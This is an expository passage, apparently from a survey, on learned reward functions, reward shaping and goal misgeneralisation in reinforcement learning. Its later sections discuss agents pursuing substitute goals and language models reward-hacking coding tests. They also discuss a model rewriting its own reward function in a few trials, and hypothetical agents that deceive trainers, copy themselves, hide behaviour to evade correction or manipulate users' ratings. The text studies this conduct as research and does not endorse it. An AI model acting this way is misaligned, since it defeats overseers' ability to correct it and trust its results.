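Six of the 21 adaptive methods in the survey preserve the optimum exactly, and all six derive the added reward from the agent's experience. None of the methods that adjust a reward according to measured performance preserves the optimum exactly. The survey presents this as a pattern in the papers it covers, not as proof that such adjustment is incompatible with preserving the optimum. These methods use an outer loop to choose whatever reward raises the score, and that process does not favour the potential form.

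A designer could impose the form by letting the outer loop adjust only the potentials. Let U(r) again be the average score by the designer's objective of an agent trained on reward r, and let $r_F$ be the designer's own reward. If the full set of candidates includes every potential-based version of $r_F$, then

$$U(r_F) \;\le\; \max_\Phi U(r_F + F_\Phi) \;\le\; \max_r U(r).$$

The left-hand inequality holds because a potential of zero leaves the designer's reward unchanged, so a perfect search over potentials also achieves training preservation. The right-hand inequality holds because a search over potentials considers fewer rewards than an unrestricted search. The difference between the last two terms is how much is lost by requiring the added reward to preserve the optimum.

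### What the guarantee costs a limited agent

Singh and colleagues argue that this drawback can be serious. Shaping is equivalent to choosing initial values, which learning gradually overwrites, so its effect wears off. In the version of their Boxes experiment where food appeared only halfway through the agent's life, a shaping reward for opening boxes would have been useful only if its effect had lasted until then. Their more basic objection is that preserving the best policy is of limited use to an agent that cannot reach it.

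The foraging agent is the clearest case. It planned completely at every step, but with a faulty model. The shaping theorem holds for any environment, including the imaginary one in the agent's model. The agent would therefore rank its actions exactly as before, and stay stuck, whatever potentials over its observations the designer added.

Shaping can persistently change the behaviour of an agent that plans only a few steps ahead, so Singh and colleagues go too far when they say that it can't produce any persistent change. If the agent looks d steps into the future, the shaping rewards it foresees add up to $\gamma^d\Phi(s_d) - \Phi(s_0)$. The potential therefore serves as an estimate of the value of the last state it foresees, much as a chess program evaluates positions that it has no time to search further. Suppose a goal worth 1 is ten steps away and the agent sees only one step ahead.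 With the designer's reward alone, all directions look equal. If the potential is the true value of each state, a step towards the goal has a shaped reward of 0 and a step away about −0.07. The agent then always heads for the goal, and the effect persists because its planning never improves.

The usual reply to the objection is that shaping speeds up learning, which matters when an agent learns from experience and has a short lifetime. The Boxes results partly support this. When food came late, the best fitness-based reward gave 0.5 for a fed step and −0.01 for a hungry one. With γ = 0.99, this is equivalent to giving 0.51 and 0 and either adding a constant potential of 1 or starting every value estimate 1 higher. As in the hungry-and-thirsty grid, a reward of 0 for hungry steps did far worse than the best reward, and shaping could have encouraged the exploration that this reward did not.

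Some theory also supports the reply. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the gain to a shorter "reward horizon", the number of decisions between an action and a reward that shows whether the action was good. When shaping makes this number small, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the problem rather than the size of the whole problem. According to *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025), certain forms of shaping provably help agents that learn a model of their environment. For agents that mostly take the best-looking action and sometimes a random one, the paper reports that efficiency depends on how optimistic the initial values are compared with the potentials, and that shaping has no direct effect on it.

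The guarantee covers the best behaviour, but not how quickly the agent learns it. Gupta and colleagues, who developed BARFI, found settings in which potential-based shaping made performance substantially worse. The potentials that help most are close to the true optimal values, and a designer who knew those would already have solved most of the task. In their grid experiments, Ng and colleagues knew the goal's position, so they could make a rough estimate from the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, because each move succeeded 80% of the time. The forager's designer had no such estimate, and even a perfect one would not have helped that agent.

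## What a learned reward does when the world changes

Most learned rewards have no equivalent of the theorem that potential-based shaping preserves optimal policies. The only evidence for them is that agents trained on them did well in certain environments. That evidence may be a poor guide after the environment, the task or the agent changes, so the claim that a learned reward still preserves the designer's objective after such a change needs separate evidence.

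*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) repeats Stuart Russell's argument that a reward carries over to new conditions better than a policy does. A little more noise in the effects of actions can make a policy useless, while the reward still describes the task. But a learned intrinsic reward may not describe the task at all, because it captures whatever helped one kind of agent do the task in one set of environments.

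### Rewards that the search cannot tell apart

An outer loop keeps the reward r with the highest average score U(r), and r affects that score only through the behaviour of the agents that train on it. If two rewards lead agents to behave alike in every training environment, they score the same, and the search cannot distinguish them however many lifetimes it runs in those environments.

Suppose the can robot trains in offices where people leave most of their cans in the kitchen, and the kitchen always has the building's only refrigerator. A bonus for entering a kitchen and a bonus for standing near a refrigerator would teach the robot the same routes, so the designer could not use training scores to distinguish them. In a new building with a laboratory full of refrigerators, the refrigerator bonus would send the robot to the laboratory.

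Two rewards can also tie because the outer loop reduces each lifetime to one number, so different behaviour can get the same score. But a score for the whole lifetime includes the agent's early mistakes, so it can separate two rewards that have the same best policies but lead the agent to learn them at different speeds.

### The Boxes agent without food

A hypothetical variation on the Boxes experiment can illustrate what happens after such a search. When food appeared only in the second half of life, the best reward that Singh and colleagues found gave −0.01 while a box was half-open and −0.05 in every other hungry state. Now suppose that food never appears and that each opening lowers the agent's fitness by one unit.

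The agent is hungry all its life. Its reward function gives each opening 0.04 more than an ordinary step, and nothing later offsets the gain. If the agent waits beside one box, it can open that box about once every 12 steps, since the box is half-open for one step, open for ten on average and closed for one. Over 20,000 steps, this gives about 1,700 openings and a fitness of about −1,700. Further learning does not help, because the agent's value estimates are already correct for its reward and the error is in the reward itself.

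The old fitness-based reward gives −0.01 in every hungry state, so all actions look equal and the agent opens boxes only by accident. It does less harm, but it doesn't learn to avoid boxes because its reward leaves out the new penalty. An agent whose reward subtracted 1 for each opening would learn to leave the boxes alone. Without the penalty, all three agents would score zero, so the learned reward does worse than the others because it encourages an act that is now penalized, not because the food is missing.

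The effect of the best reward from the version with food throughout is harder to predict, though it looks more dangerous because it gives 0.1 or 0.2 for a half-open box. If both boxes are closed, opening one gives the agent 0.1 instead of −0.02. But for about ten steps afterwards it gets −0.05 per step instead of −0.02, so it loses more than it gained. Opening the second box while the first is still open does increase total reward, because the agent gets 0.2 and then −0.01 per step instead of −0.05. The agent would therefore gain from opening boxes only if they were close enough together for it to keep both open much of the time. The search chose these numbers in a world where opened boxes provided food, and we cannot tell from the scores in that world whether opening boxes would increase total reward without food.

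### Rewards that agree in one world and conflict in the next

The mathematics of this problem comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards fit the same data equally well. If several rewards would produce exactly the same data, no amount of that data, nor anything computed from it, can show which one is the true reward. The reward is then only partially identifiable.

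The argument also applies to an outer loop, although there is no expert to observe. If several rewards produce the same behaviour in training, a score computed from that behaviour cannot distinguish them.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example on a grid with a slippery floor. An agent that chooses "right" moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other three directions work the same way. The following two rewards depend on where the agent ends up and fit their description:

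| Resulting move | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, choosing "right" earns an average of (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 under the first reward and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under the second. Choosing "left" earns −1 under both, and "up" and "down" earn 0. An agent that plans with these averages behaves the same with either reward. If the floor dries and every move goes where the agent intends, the agent goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

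Skalse and colleagues proved a general version for any two worlds with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. For any reward, a second reward can be chosen that gives every action in every state the same expected reward as the first in the old world. It can also be chosen to give any values as expected rewards in the new world, for every state and action where the transition probabilities differ.

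The result requires that the reward can depend on the state in which the agent arrives. A reward that depends only on the current state and action lacks this particular freedom. Designers may still want this dependence on the next state, because the learned rewards of Zheng and colleagues carried over to agents with new actions by responding to changes of state. The result also concerns expected rewards. An agent that learns by trial and error might learn more slowly from the second reward above, because its values vary more, and an outer loop could pick up that difference.

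Changing the agent's discount factor can have the same effect as changing the floor. Suppose an agent can go straight to a goal and earn 1, or take a two-step detour and earn nothing. A learned reward adds 90 to the first step of the detour and subtracts 100 from the second. With γ = 0.9, the detour is worth 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so the agent goes straight to the goal. With γ = 0.88, the detour is worth 90 − 88 = 2, and the agent takes it.

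The added amounts are potential-based shaping, with a potential of 100 at the halfway point and a discount factor of 0.9. This shaping leaves the best policies unchanged under any transition probabilities, but only if the agent keeps the discount factor the designer used to compute the shaping. Skalse and Abate also proved a converse, that if two rewards rank all probability distributions over whole paths from the same starting state in the same order, they can differ only by potential-based shaping and multiplication by a positive constant. Most of the learned rewards in the Boxes, foraging and curiosity experiments differ from the designer's reward by much more than that.

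### How bad the disagreement can get

Skalse and Abate's results show that even if the old and new worlds are similar, the learned reward's best policies are not guaranteed to be similar to the right ones. The earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) included the presumption that they would be.

The disagreement between two rewards in a given world can be measured as a distance between 0 and 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies alike. This distance puts both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret, the most that an agent could lose by one reward when it maximises the other. If the transition probabilities change in even one state, two rewards that fit the same behaviour in the old world can be at the maximum distance of 1 in the new one. The same is true if the discount factor changes at all, provided that in at least one state the agent's actions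 affect where it goes next. Both theorems cover three standard models of how behaviour arises from reward, including perfectly optimal behaviour.

These are worst cases, and the second reward on the slippery floor is contrived. Skalse and Abate note that the prospects improve if the true reward is probably simple and the learning method favours simple rewards. That might help a search over short formulas, but there is less reason to expect it to help with a large network that computes a reward from an agent's whole history.

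Regret can also be high when a learned reward closely matches the designer's scores on average. Suppose a designer fits a reward to records of the can robot, in which searching for cans should score 1 and pressing the emergency stop should score 0. The fitted reward gives 1 for searching but, by mistake, 10 for the emergency stop. If the stop appears once in 10,000 recorded steps, the average error is only 0.001. But a robot that trains on this reward will press the stop at every opportunity, so an action that was rare in the records becomes its usual behaviour, and it scores 0 on the designer's scale.

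A small enough average error would prevent this reversal. The errors on the two actions must add up to at least 1 to reverse their order, so if each action makes up at least a fraction p of the records, the average error must be at least p. An average error below 0.0001 would therefore have prevented the reversal in the example, but an error of 0.001 did not. In a realistic problem, many actions are far rarer than one in 10,000, so the required accuracy may not be achievable.

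Averaging over environments causes a similar problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers agents whose average training score is close to the best possible but falls short of it. Suppose that in 999 of 1,000 training levels, a substitute goal leads to the same behaviour as the real one. An agent that pursues the substitute could average 0.999 out of 1, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average could produce this agent. If the two goals lead to different behaviour in most new levels, the agent fails most of them.

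The paper proves that near-optimal average performance permits such a failure, while near-optimal minimax regret rules it out. Under minimax regret, an agent is judged by the level where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. In the example, the agent with the substitute goal has a regret of 1 on the one level that differs from the rest, and its good results elsewhere do not offset this. The theorem is about choosing policies, but a designer could apply the same standard to rewards, keeping the one whose agents have the smallest worst-case regret across environments. Neither average performance nor minimax regret accounts for environments that the designer never included.

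### What transfers, and after which change

Most of the theorems that rule out a guarantee assume that all the evidence comes from one world. Evidence from several worlds can remove much of the ambiguity. For example, the two rewards in the table are equivalent on the slippery floor, but a single trial on a dry floor is enough to tell them apart.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a reward inferred from two experts can transfer to any transition probabilities if the experts share the same true reward and act in sufficiently different worlds. They measured the difference between the worlds as an angle, which replaces an earlier yes-or-no test. With only one expert, they could guarantee transfer only for small changes in the transition probabilities, and under a further condition.

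In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Villin, Freihaut and colleagues let the learner choose where the expert demonstrates the task. At first it goes through all the available worlds in turn. Once its estimate of the reward is reliable enough, it picks the world that would add most to what it has already learned. After n rounds, the bound on the loss in any available world shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, however many worlds there are. For other worlds, the bound shrinks at the same rate, but an error remains from parts of the reward that none of the available worlds can reveal. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

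These guarantees depend on favourable assumptions. Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the current state and action, which excludes the trick on the slippery floor. They also assume an expert that is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness, and any shortfall in the expert adds to the error. A designer searching for an intrinsic reward usually has no such expert, but could still apply the principle by testing the leading candidates in worlds where their agents would behave differently, instead of running more lifetimes in familiar ones.

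Learned intrinsic rewards have worked in some tests where the environment or task changed, but the results weaken as the change grows. Pappalardo and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both found that the learned rewards still helped on types of task that the search had not used, though success dropped there. Cheng and colleagues tested agents that had finished training, so finding out what agents would learn from the reward on those tasks would require training new ones there with the old formula.

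The most encouraging result for changed agents comes from Zheng and colleagues, who found that learned rewards transferred to new action spaces and a new learning algorithm, although the tasks still came from the training distribution. Other changes to the agent can turn a helpful reward into a harmful one. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait world, a longer life can have this effect. Correcting an agent's faulty model can do the same if the reward compensated for the model's errors. An upgrade that would make an agent more capable with the designer's reward can therefore make it worse with a learned one.

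### Evolution as an outer loop

Biological evolution has run the same kind of search for far longer. People inherit a liking for sweet food. When most sweet food was ripe fruit or honey, this liking led them to energy they needed. It now also rewards drinking soft drinks, which contributes to obesity and tooth decay. Sexual desire once led fairly reliably to children, but contraception has made that link less reliable. In both cases the inherited reward has stayed the same, but its link to reproductive success has changed.

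Other famous mismatches are less exact parallels. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl toward the brightest horizon, which used to be the sea and may now be a lit street. They have no time to learn this from reward, so their behavior is closer to an inherited policy that has failed. By contrast, a child uses an old reward to learn which foods to seek in the world where it grows up, just as a new agent can be trained under new conditions with a reward learned earlier.

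Even researchers who infer fitness from an animal's rewards must assume that its environment is stable. In *A Reward-driven Model of Darwinian Fitness*, Teichmann, Alonso and Broom (2015) estimate how much a meal contributes to a predator's fitness from the resources the predator uses for hunting, digestion and recovery from toxins. They assume that the predator and prey populations have reached a balance, and they say the calculation fails if the populations fluctuate widely.

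*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a model to show how closely selection can fit behaviour to the environment. In each generation, all copies of an agent face the same choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, and only those that choose the rewarded action reproduce. If the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and conduct in 20%, a population in which every copy chooses the task dies out the first time conduct is rewarded. The population grows fastest in the long run if 80% of copies choose the task and 20% choose conduct, although copies then reproduce only 68% of the time on average.

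Suppose that each successful copy leaves two descendants. The long-run growth factor per generation is then

$$2 \times 0.8^{0.8} \times 0.2^{0.2} \approx 1.21.$$

If the environment changes so that it rewards conduct 80% of the time, the same population shrinks by almost half per generation, because its growth factor becomes 2 × 0.8^0.2 × 0.2^0.8 ≈ 0.53. If the population's proportions were reversed to match, it would again grow by 21% per generation. It shrinks because selection had fitted it only to the old frequencies.

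Brennan and colleagues also consider a test environment that rewards only the task. Selection there favours copies that always choose the task, because any tendency toward good conduct slows growth. The search therefore removes a trait that the population will need later, rather than leaving candidates with and without it tied. Agents in the model can recover if they keep learning from what the new environment rewards. The Boxes agent cannot recover this way, because its reward stays fixed and its fitness never enters its learning.

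### The dispute over what evolution shows about AI

Some researchers, most prominently Eliezer Yudkowsky, treat human desires as a warning about AI. Evolution selected for reproductive success over a very long time and produced humans who want ice cream and use contraception. By analogy, training an AI hard on one objective may produce a system that pursues a different one, and the difference may become clear only in new circumstances.

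Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected in 2023 that this compares the wrong things. Evolution shaped brains only indirectly, by selecting genes that build a brain and its reward system, and each brain then learned during its own lifetime. A modern person who loves ice cream has eaten it and found it rewarding. An ancestor who never tasted it and a descendant who eats it every week are two learners with different training data, not one trained system whose goals went wrong in a new setting. Pope considers ordinary AI training much closer to learning within a lifetime, because the developer's procedure adjusts the system itself and rewards particular behaviour. On this view, the ice cream example shows that developers should avoid rewarding a system for behaviour they don't want.

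The objection has force against a direct inference from evolution to a model that trains on its developer's own reward. One reply is that developers' rewards are substitutes too, and a developer may not notice that a system is earning reward for the wrong thing. For learned intrinsic rewards, Pope's distinction makes the comparison with evolution closer. An outer loop selects a reward, and a new agent then learns from it, perhaps in a world that the outer loop never tested. Ice cream is an example of exactly that failure. (Whether an agent comes to want its reward at all is a separate question.)

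A reward may keep working through several large changes in the world and fail after the next. Human drives may be an example. They continued to serve reproduction through farming, cities and industry, and there are now about eight billion people, which is an objection to the view that evolution's rewards have failed. The usual answer is that past population growth does not show that the drives still work, and that birth rates have fallen below replacement in many countries where contraception is easy to get.

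The analogy is weakest where designers have options that evolution lacks. Natural selection can act on the harm a taste for sugar does in a world with supermarkets only after that world exists, and it then needs many generations to correct the taste. A designer can simulate a changed world in advance and run the search again. Simulating one lifetime in a world where opening boxes reduced fitness would have exposed the flaw in the Boxes reward, if someone had thought to do it.

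## When the trained agent pursues something other than its reward

Simulating a changed world can expose a bad reward before anyone relies on it. But the designer deploys an agent trained on the learned reward, and that agent may pursue something else. The designer's objective can therefore be distorted twice, first when the reward is learned and again when the agent is trained on it, and a perfect learned reward prevents only the first distortion.

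Suppose a designer wants an agent to open chests, and each chest takes a key. If the reward function also rewards collecting keys, the agent may hoard them because of a flaw in the reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it. Learned intrinsic rewards often include such means because rewarding them helps, as with the penalty for thirst in the hungry-and-thirsty grid. But an agent may also learn to hoard keys when it is rewarded only for opening chests. The problem is then the second gap, between the reward and what the agent pursues.

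One way to tell the two apart is to keep training the agent on the same reward in the new situation. If the reward is sound, further training can correct the agent. The Boxes agent in a world without food would go on opening boxes even with further training, because its value estimates already match its reward.

Researchers usually call the first problem outer misalignment or specification gaming, and the second inner misalignment or goal misgeneralisation. The names get confusing when the reward itself comes from a search, and Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The technical alignment problem*, warns that people use them in two ways. For example, the mismatch between a sweet tooth and reproductive success is an inner problem if evolution is treated as the trainer, but an outer one if the inherited reward is treated as the programmer's code.

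### Coins, cheese and keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first clear demonstrations of the second gap. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. The experimenters trained agents on many levels, always with the coin at the far right. After training, they moved the coin. The table shows this experiment and three others.

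| Task | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | Yellow line in a random place | Yellow gem and red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

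The reward was correct throughout, and the agents kept their skills. In CoinRun, they still dodged the obstacles. They also missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so they weren't entirely indifferent to the coin.

The maze with a line is the weakest case, because training left unclear whether the goal was the color yellow or the shape. Keys and chests is a stronger case, because the agent collected surplus keys even though they earn nothing and fetching them delays the reward for the remaining chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

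Langosco and colleagues separated wrong goals from incompetence by testing whether an agent's path was better explained by the agent heading for some goal or by it following a rule with no goal behind it. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low but the goal explanation fits better. In a small grid, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent walking to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for an agent that got stuck after its starting point moved.

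Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that are easier to learn than the real goal because they involve simpler features or come up more often. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, which they cite, the outer loop put a useful substitute into the reward function. In the keys-and-chests environment, ordinary training seems to have produced a substitute inside the agent that is not part of the reward function.

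### Three accounts of the second gap

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives the best-known account of how this can happen. Training searches for a policy that scores well, and the policy it finds may itself work by searching through possible plans and picking the best by some internal standard. That standard only has to lead to good behaviour in training, so it may not match the reward.

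Langosco and colleagues point out that their CoinRun experiments don't test whether the agent contains a learned search procedure, and that an agent can pursue the wrong goal without one. An agent that does contain one could also cause trouble without any change in the environment, for example by deceiving its trainers during training.

In *What is inner alignment?*, Jan Leike describes an agent that is trained on one new task after another and receives observations but not its reward. The training procedure computes the reward r = f(o) from each observation o and uses the total to adjust the agent. To do well on a new task, the agent's network must form its own approximation of f.

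Leike's toy example uses slot machines that return an observation instead of money. Suppose each machine has a red and a green lamp, and the hidden reward is the brightness of the red one. In training the two lamps are always equally bright, so a network that treats the green lamp's brightness as the reward does perfectly. Later it has to choose between machine A, with red at 1 and green at 0.2, and machine B, with red at 0.4 and green at 0.9. It sensibly tries both, but settles on B and gets 0.4 per pull instead of 1. Leike suggests that a language model could similarly infer the wrong goal for a task from the examples in its prompt, and then plan well for that goal.

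Byrnes attributes the mistake to the value function. An agent that plans must judge a plan before carrying it out, so it relies on its learned estimate of future reward. This estimate is least reliable for unusual plans. The actual reward corrects it only after the agent has acted, which is too late for some plans. Byrnes's examples are plans to copy the agent to another computer and to rewrite the reward function.

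He gives the familiar example of people who refuse an addictive drug. Taking it would be highly rewarding, but they judge the plan to be bad and so never collect the reward. Some alcoholics go further and take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect edits their own reward. This is wise from the person's point of view, but a programmer who wrote the reward would see an agent that has escaped it.

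The accounts differ in what the agent must contain. Hubinger and colleagues' account requires a learned search procedure, and Leike's requires a learned representation of the reward, both of which may be hard to locate in a network. Byrnes's account requires only a value function, which the designer built in deliberately and can at least find.

Another CoinRun test bears on Byrnes's account. The value function gave high values near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference, so it had indeed learned to value the wrong thing. But when the experimenters made the end wall permeable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it reached it, even though the value function gave the highest value to the spot just before it. This agent's policy chooses actions directly and uses the value function only during training, so the two could learn different substitutes.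 Byrnes's account fits agents that use their value estimates when they plan.

### Is reward what an agent seeks?

All three accounts allow an agent to miss its reward. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that missing it should be the normal expectation. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the update after an action is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

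where G is the return that followed. The reward sets the size and direction of the change to the policy. It isn't an input to the policy, which would behave exactly the same if someone switched the reward off after training.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts away trash. According to Turner, each press strengthens whatever processing led to the act, and that processing was probably about trash. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it. Pressing it might even make the robot care about buttons, and then it would put away less trash.

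Training selects for high reward, but it need not produce agents that seek reward. Turner argues that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing creatures that seek it above all. An agent can also score equally well by seeking something that always accompanies reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object in training, an agent that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward.

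Turner limits the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning. Replies in the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) point out that even these methods can produce a policy that tracks reward. For example, an agent might choose between two levers that swap payoffs from time to time. If the left lever has the higher payoff at first, a network with no inputs learns to pull it and keeps pulling it after a swap, until retraining slowly changes the policy. A network that has memory and receives its past rewards as input can learn a policy that switches levers after a swap, even with its parameters frozen.

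Suppose the good lever pays nine times in ten, the bad one pays once in ten, and the levers have a 1% chance of swapping before each pull. A failure is nine times as likely if the levers have swapped. If the agent was sure it had the good lever, two failures in a row raise the odds of a swap to about 0.9 to 1, and a third raises them to about 8 to 1. The best policy therefore switches after the third failure, and training on reward pushes the network toward that policy.

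The example shows that such training can produce reward-tracking behaviour. It doesn't show that the network would choose reward over its task, because here they are the same thing. To meet Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, an agent must reliably take the reward and leave the task undone in a case where the two differ.

In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), Turner argues that a language model that cheats on a coding task by writing the expected test results into its program has found an unintended way to pass the tests, but hasn't pursued the reward signal itself. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its Claude model step by step toward rewriting its own reward function, which the model did in 8 of 33,000 trials. The experiment tested one model under one set of conditions, and Turner now thinks reward-seeking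 is more likely than he did in 2022. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about it from the start. A commenter adds that some models seem to pursue "solving the task" in a sense closer to the reward than to what people intended, which may be dangerous for much the same reasons as pursuing reward itself.

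*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) compares three rival hypotheses about a trained AI's motives: it seeks reward, it follows a patchwork of habits, or it pursues an almost arbitrary long-term goal. All three fit the same training. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that motives indistinguishable in training can have radically different results in deployment, and that the model leaves out how an AI's motives might change as it reflects on them.

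Whether an agent learns to pursue its reward may depend on how varied its training tasks are. In the toy model of *Physics of RL* (2026), more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to become dominant, even when it starts out rare. With a hundred kinds of task, a habit that suits one kind is strengthened on that kind, while reasoning about how to earn reward could be strengthened on all hundred. If this holds for real systems, diverse training would narrow the second gap, but the resulting reward-seeking agents would also seek out any errors in the reward.

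### Which goal an agent learns

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the yellow-gem result in a simplified 5-by-5 maze. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object with a particular colour and shape, then trained copies of them to find a second object. For every pair drawn from 24 objects, they recorded which object each agent reached first in 100 mazes.

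The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the chance of choosing A over B depended only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted which object was chosen more often in about 90% of the others. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the earlier maze result, so the more important feature probably depends on the objects and network.

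Goals from the first stage also survived the second, even when the second goal didn't include them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the agent goes to a red cross with probability σ(w₁ + w₂), where σ is the logistic function, w₁ is the pull of red and w₂ is the pull of the cross shape. If both start at 0, the slope for w₂ is 0.25. If earlier training has already raised w₁ to 3, the agent goes to the cross 95% of the time and the slope is only 0.045, so it learns to value the shape at less than a fifth of the speed. Brown and Young's own model also simulates how training changes a few hidden numbers, and it predicts the preferences of agents trained in ways it was not fitted to. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* reports a related result, that the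 solution a model learns can depend on which strategies it happens to try first.

Some methods change the reward during training, such as the full version of DERL or the evolving reward weights in Capture the Flag. An agent trained this way may keep goals from an early reward, so a designer who examines only the last one could miss them.

### More varied training, and training on the right levels

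The simplest remedy is to include training situations where pursuing the real goal requires different behaviour from pursuing its substitutes. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. The problem was harder to fix in the cheese maze, where agents kept using location as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

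*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* measured how many training levels must distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one for an agent to learn the intended goal. When levels were drawn at random from a fixed mix, agents in the cheese maze and the keys-and-chests environment learned the wrong goal unless about 10% of levels distinguished the two. In another maze, 1% was enough. The alternative method stored the levels where the agent seemed to fall furthest short of the best possible return and trained on those. In the cheese maze, every version of this method worked with 1%. The most advanced version, which edited levels and knew the best possible return for each, worked in all three environments even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

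A designer usually doesn't know the best possible return and has to estimate it from the best the agent has achieved. Suppose a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one. The estimated shortfall is 0 when the true shortfall is 2, so the method may discard the level the agent most needs. In keys and chests, the level-editing method with estimated returns did worse than random levels.

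The method also depends on the reward being right in the rare levels it selects. If a learned reward is wrong there, the method will train the agent to follow the error more closely. Measuring the shortfall with the designer's objective, where that is available, could avoid this.

A planning agent can instead check its goals as it acts. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds an evaluator that can reject bad goals before the agent pursues them. Checking only whether the agent can reach a goal would not rule out an empty corner of the maze, which is easy to reach.

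Leike proposes continuing to retrain the agent, which is possible if the designer has a reward that is trustworthy in the new situation. The designer would have to notice the change, update the reward quickly enough, and keep the agent out of dangerous situations in the meantime. The agent may cause the change itself. In Leike's example, a game-playing model is so rude that its users leave, and their replacements prefer games whose rules it misunderstands.

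### Rewards from the world, adjusted by users

David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed a continuing correction of this kind in a 2025 preprint, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurable facts about the world, such as costs, exam results or energy use. A neural network would choose and combine these measurements to suit a user's request. For "improve my fitness", the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's reported satisfaction would then adjust the network. Byrnes quotes the proposal at length in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025).

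This is the two-loop method with a person's feedback as the designer's objective. A footnote in the preprint describes the inner reward as an intrinsic reward function. Silver and Sutton argue that a little human feedback could guide a lot of learning this way. In a podcast, Silver discussed the thought experiment of an AI that covers the world in paperclips because someone asked for as many as possible. He said that if the reward responded to people's distress, it would change as soon as the paperclips began to upset them.

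Byrnes first objects that an agent could score well on each of these rewards by bad means. An agent rewarded for steps could strap the user's tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for exam results could bribe the examiner. Feedback doesn't remove the problem, because a capable agent could pressure or manipulate the user into giving good ratings. Choosing flexibly among a hundred measurements doesn't help either if every combination is dangerous when a powerful agent pursues it. Even if some combination were safe, the agent's value function could still misjudge it.

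Byrnes accepts that developers can fix today's agents by watching for bad behaviour, changing the reward and training again. He expects this to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for instance by hiding what it is doing. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) he predicts that both kinds of failure will become serious problems again if reinforcement learning displaces today's language models, because he thinks much of those models' good behaviour comes from imitating people.

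Some evidence supports the proposal for agents of limited ability. The outer loops of DERL and BARFI corrected misleading rewards when the damage showed up in the score. A user who notices the paint shaker can give a bad rating, and the network can then reduce the weight on steps, which a fixed reward would not allow. Byrnes offers examples rather than a proof for the claim that every combination is dangerous, and the examples involve agents able to coerce people or evade shutdown. Silver and Sutton present their idea as a sketch of one possible approach, and Silver said that making it safe would take an enormous amount of research.

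If the user rates the agent after looking only at the step count on a screen, the paint shaker gets a good rating as well as a high reward, so the outer loop gives steps more weight.

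## How a learned reward can be inspected

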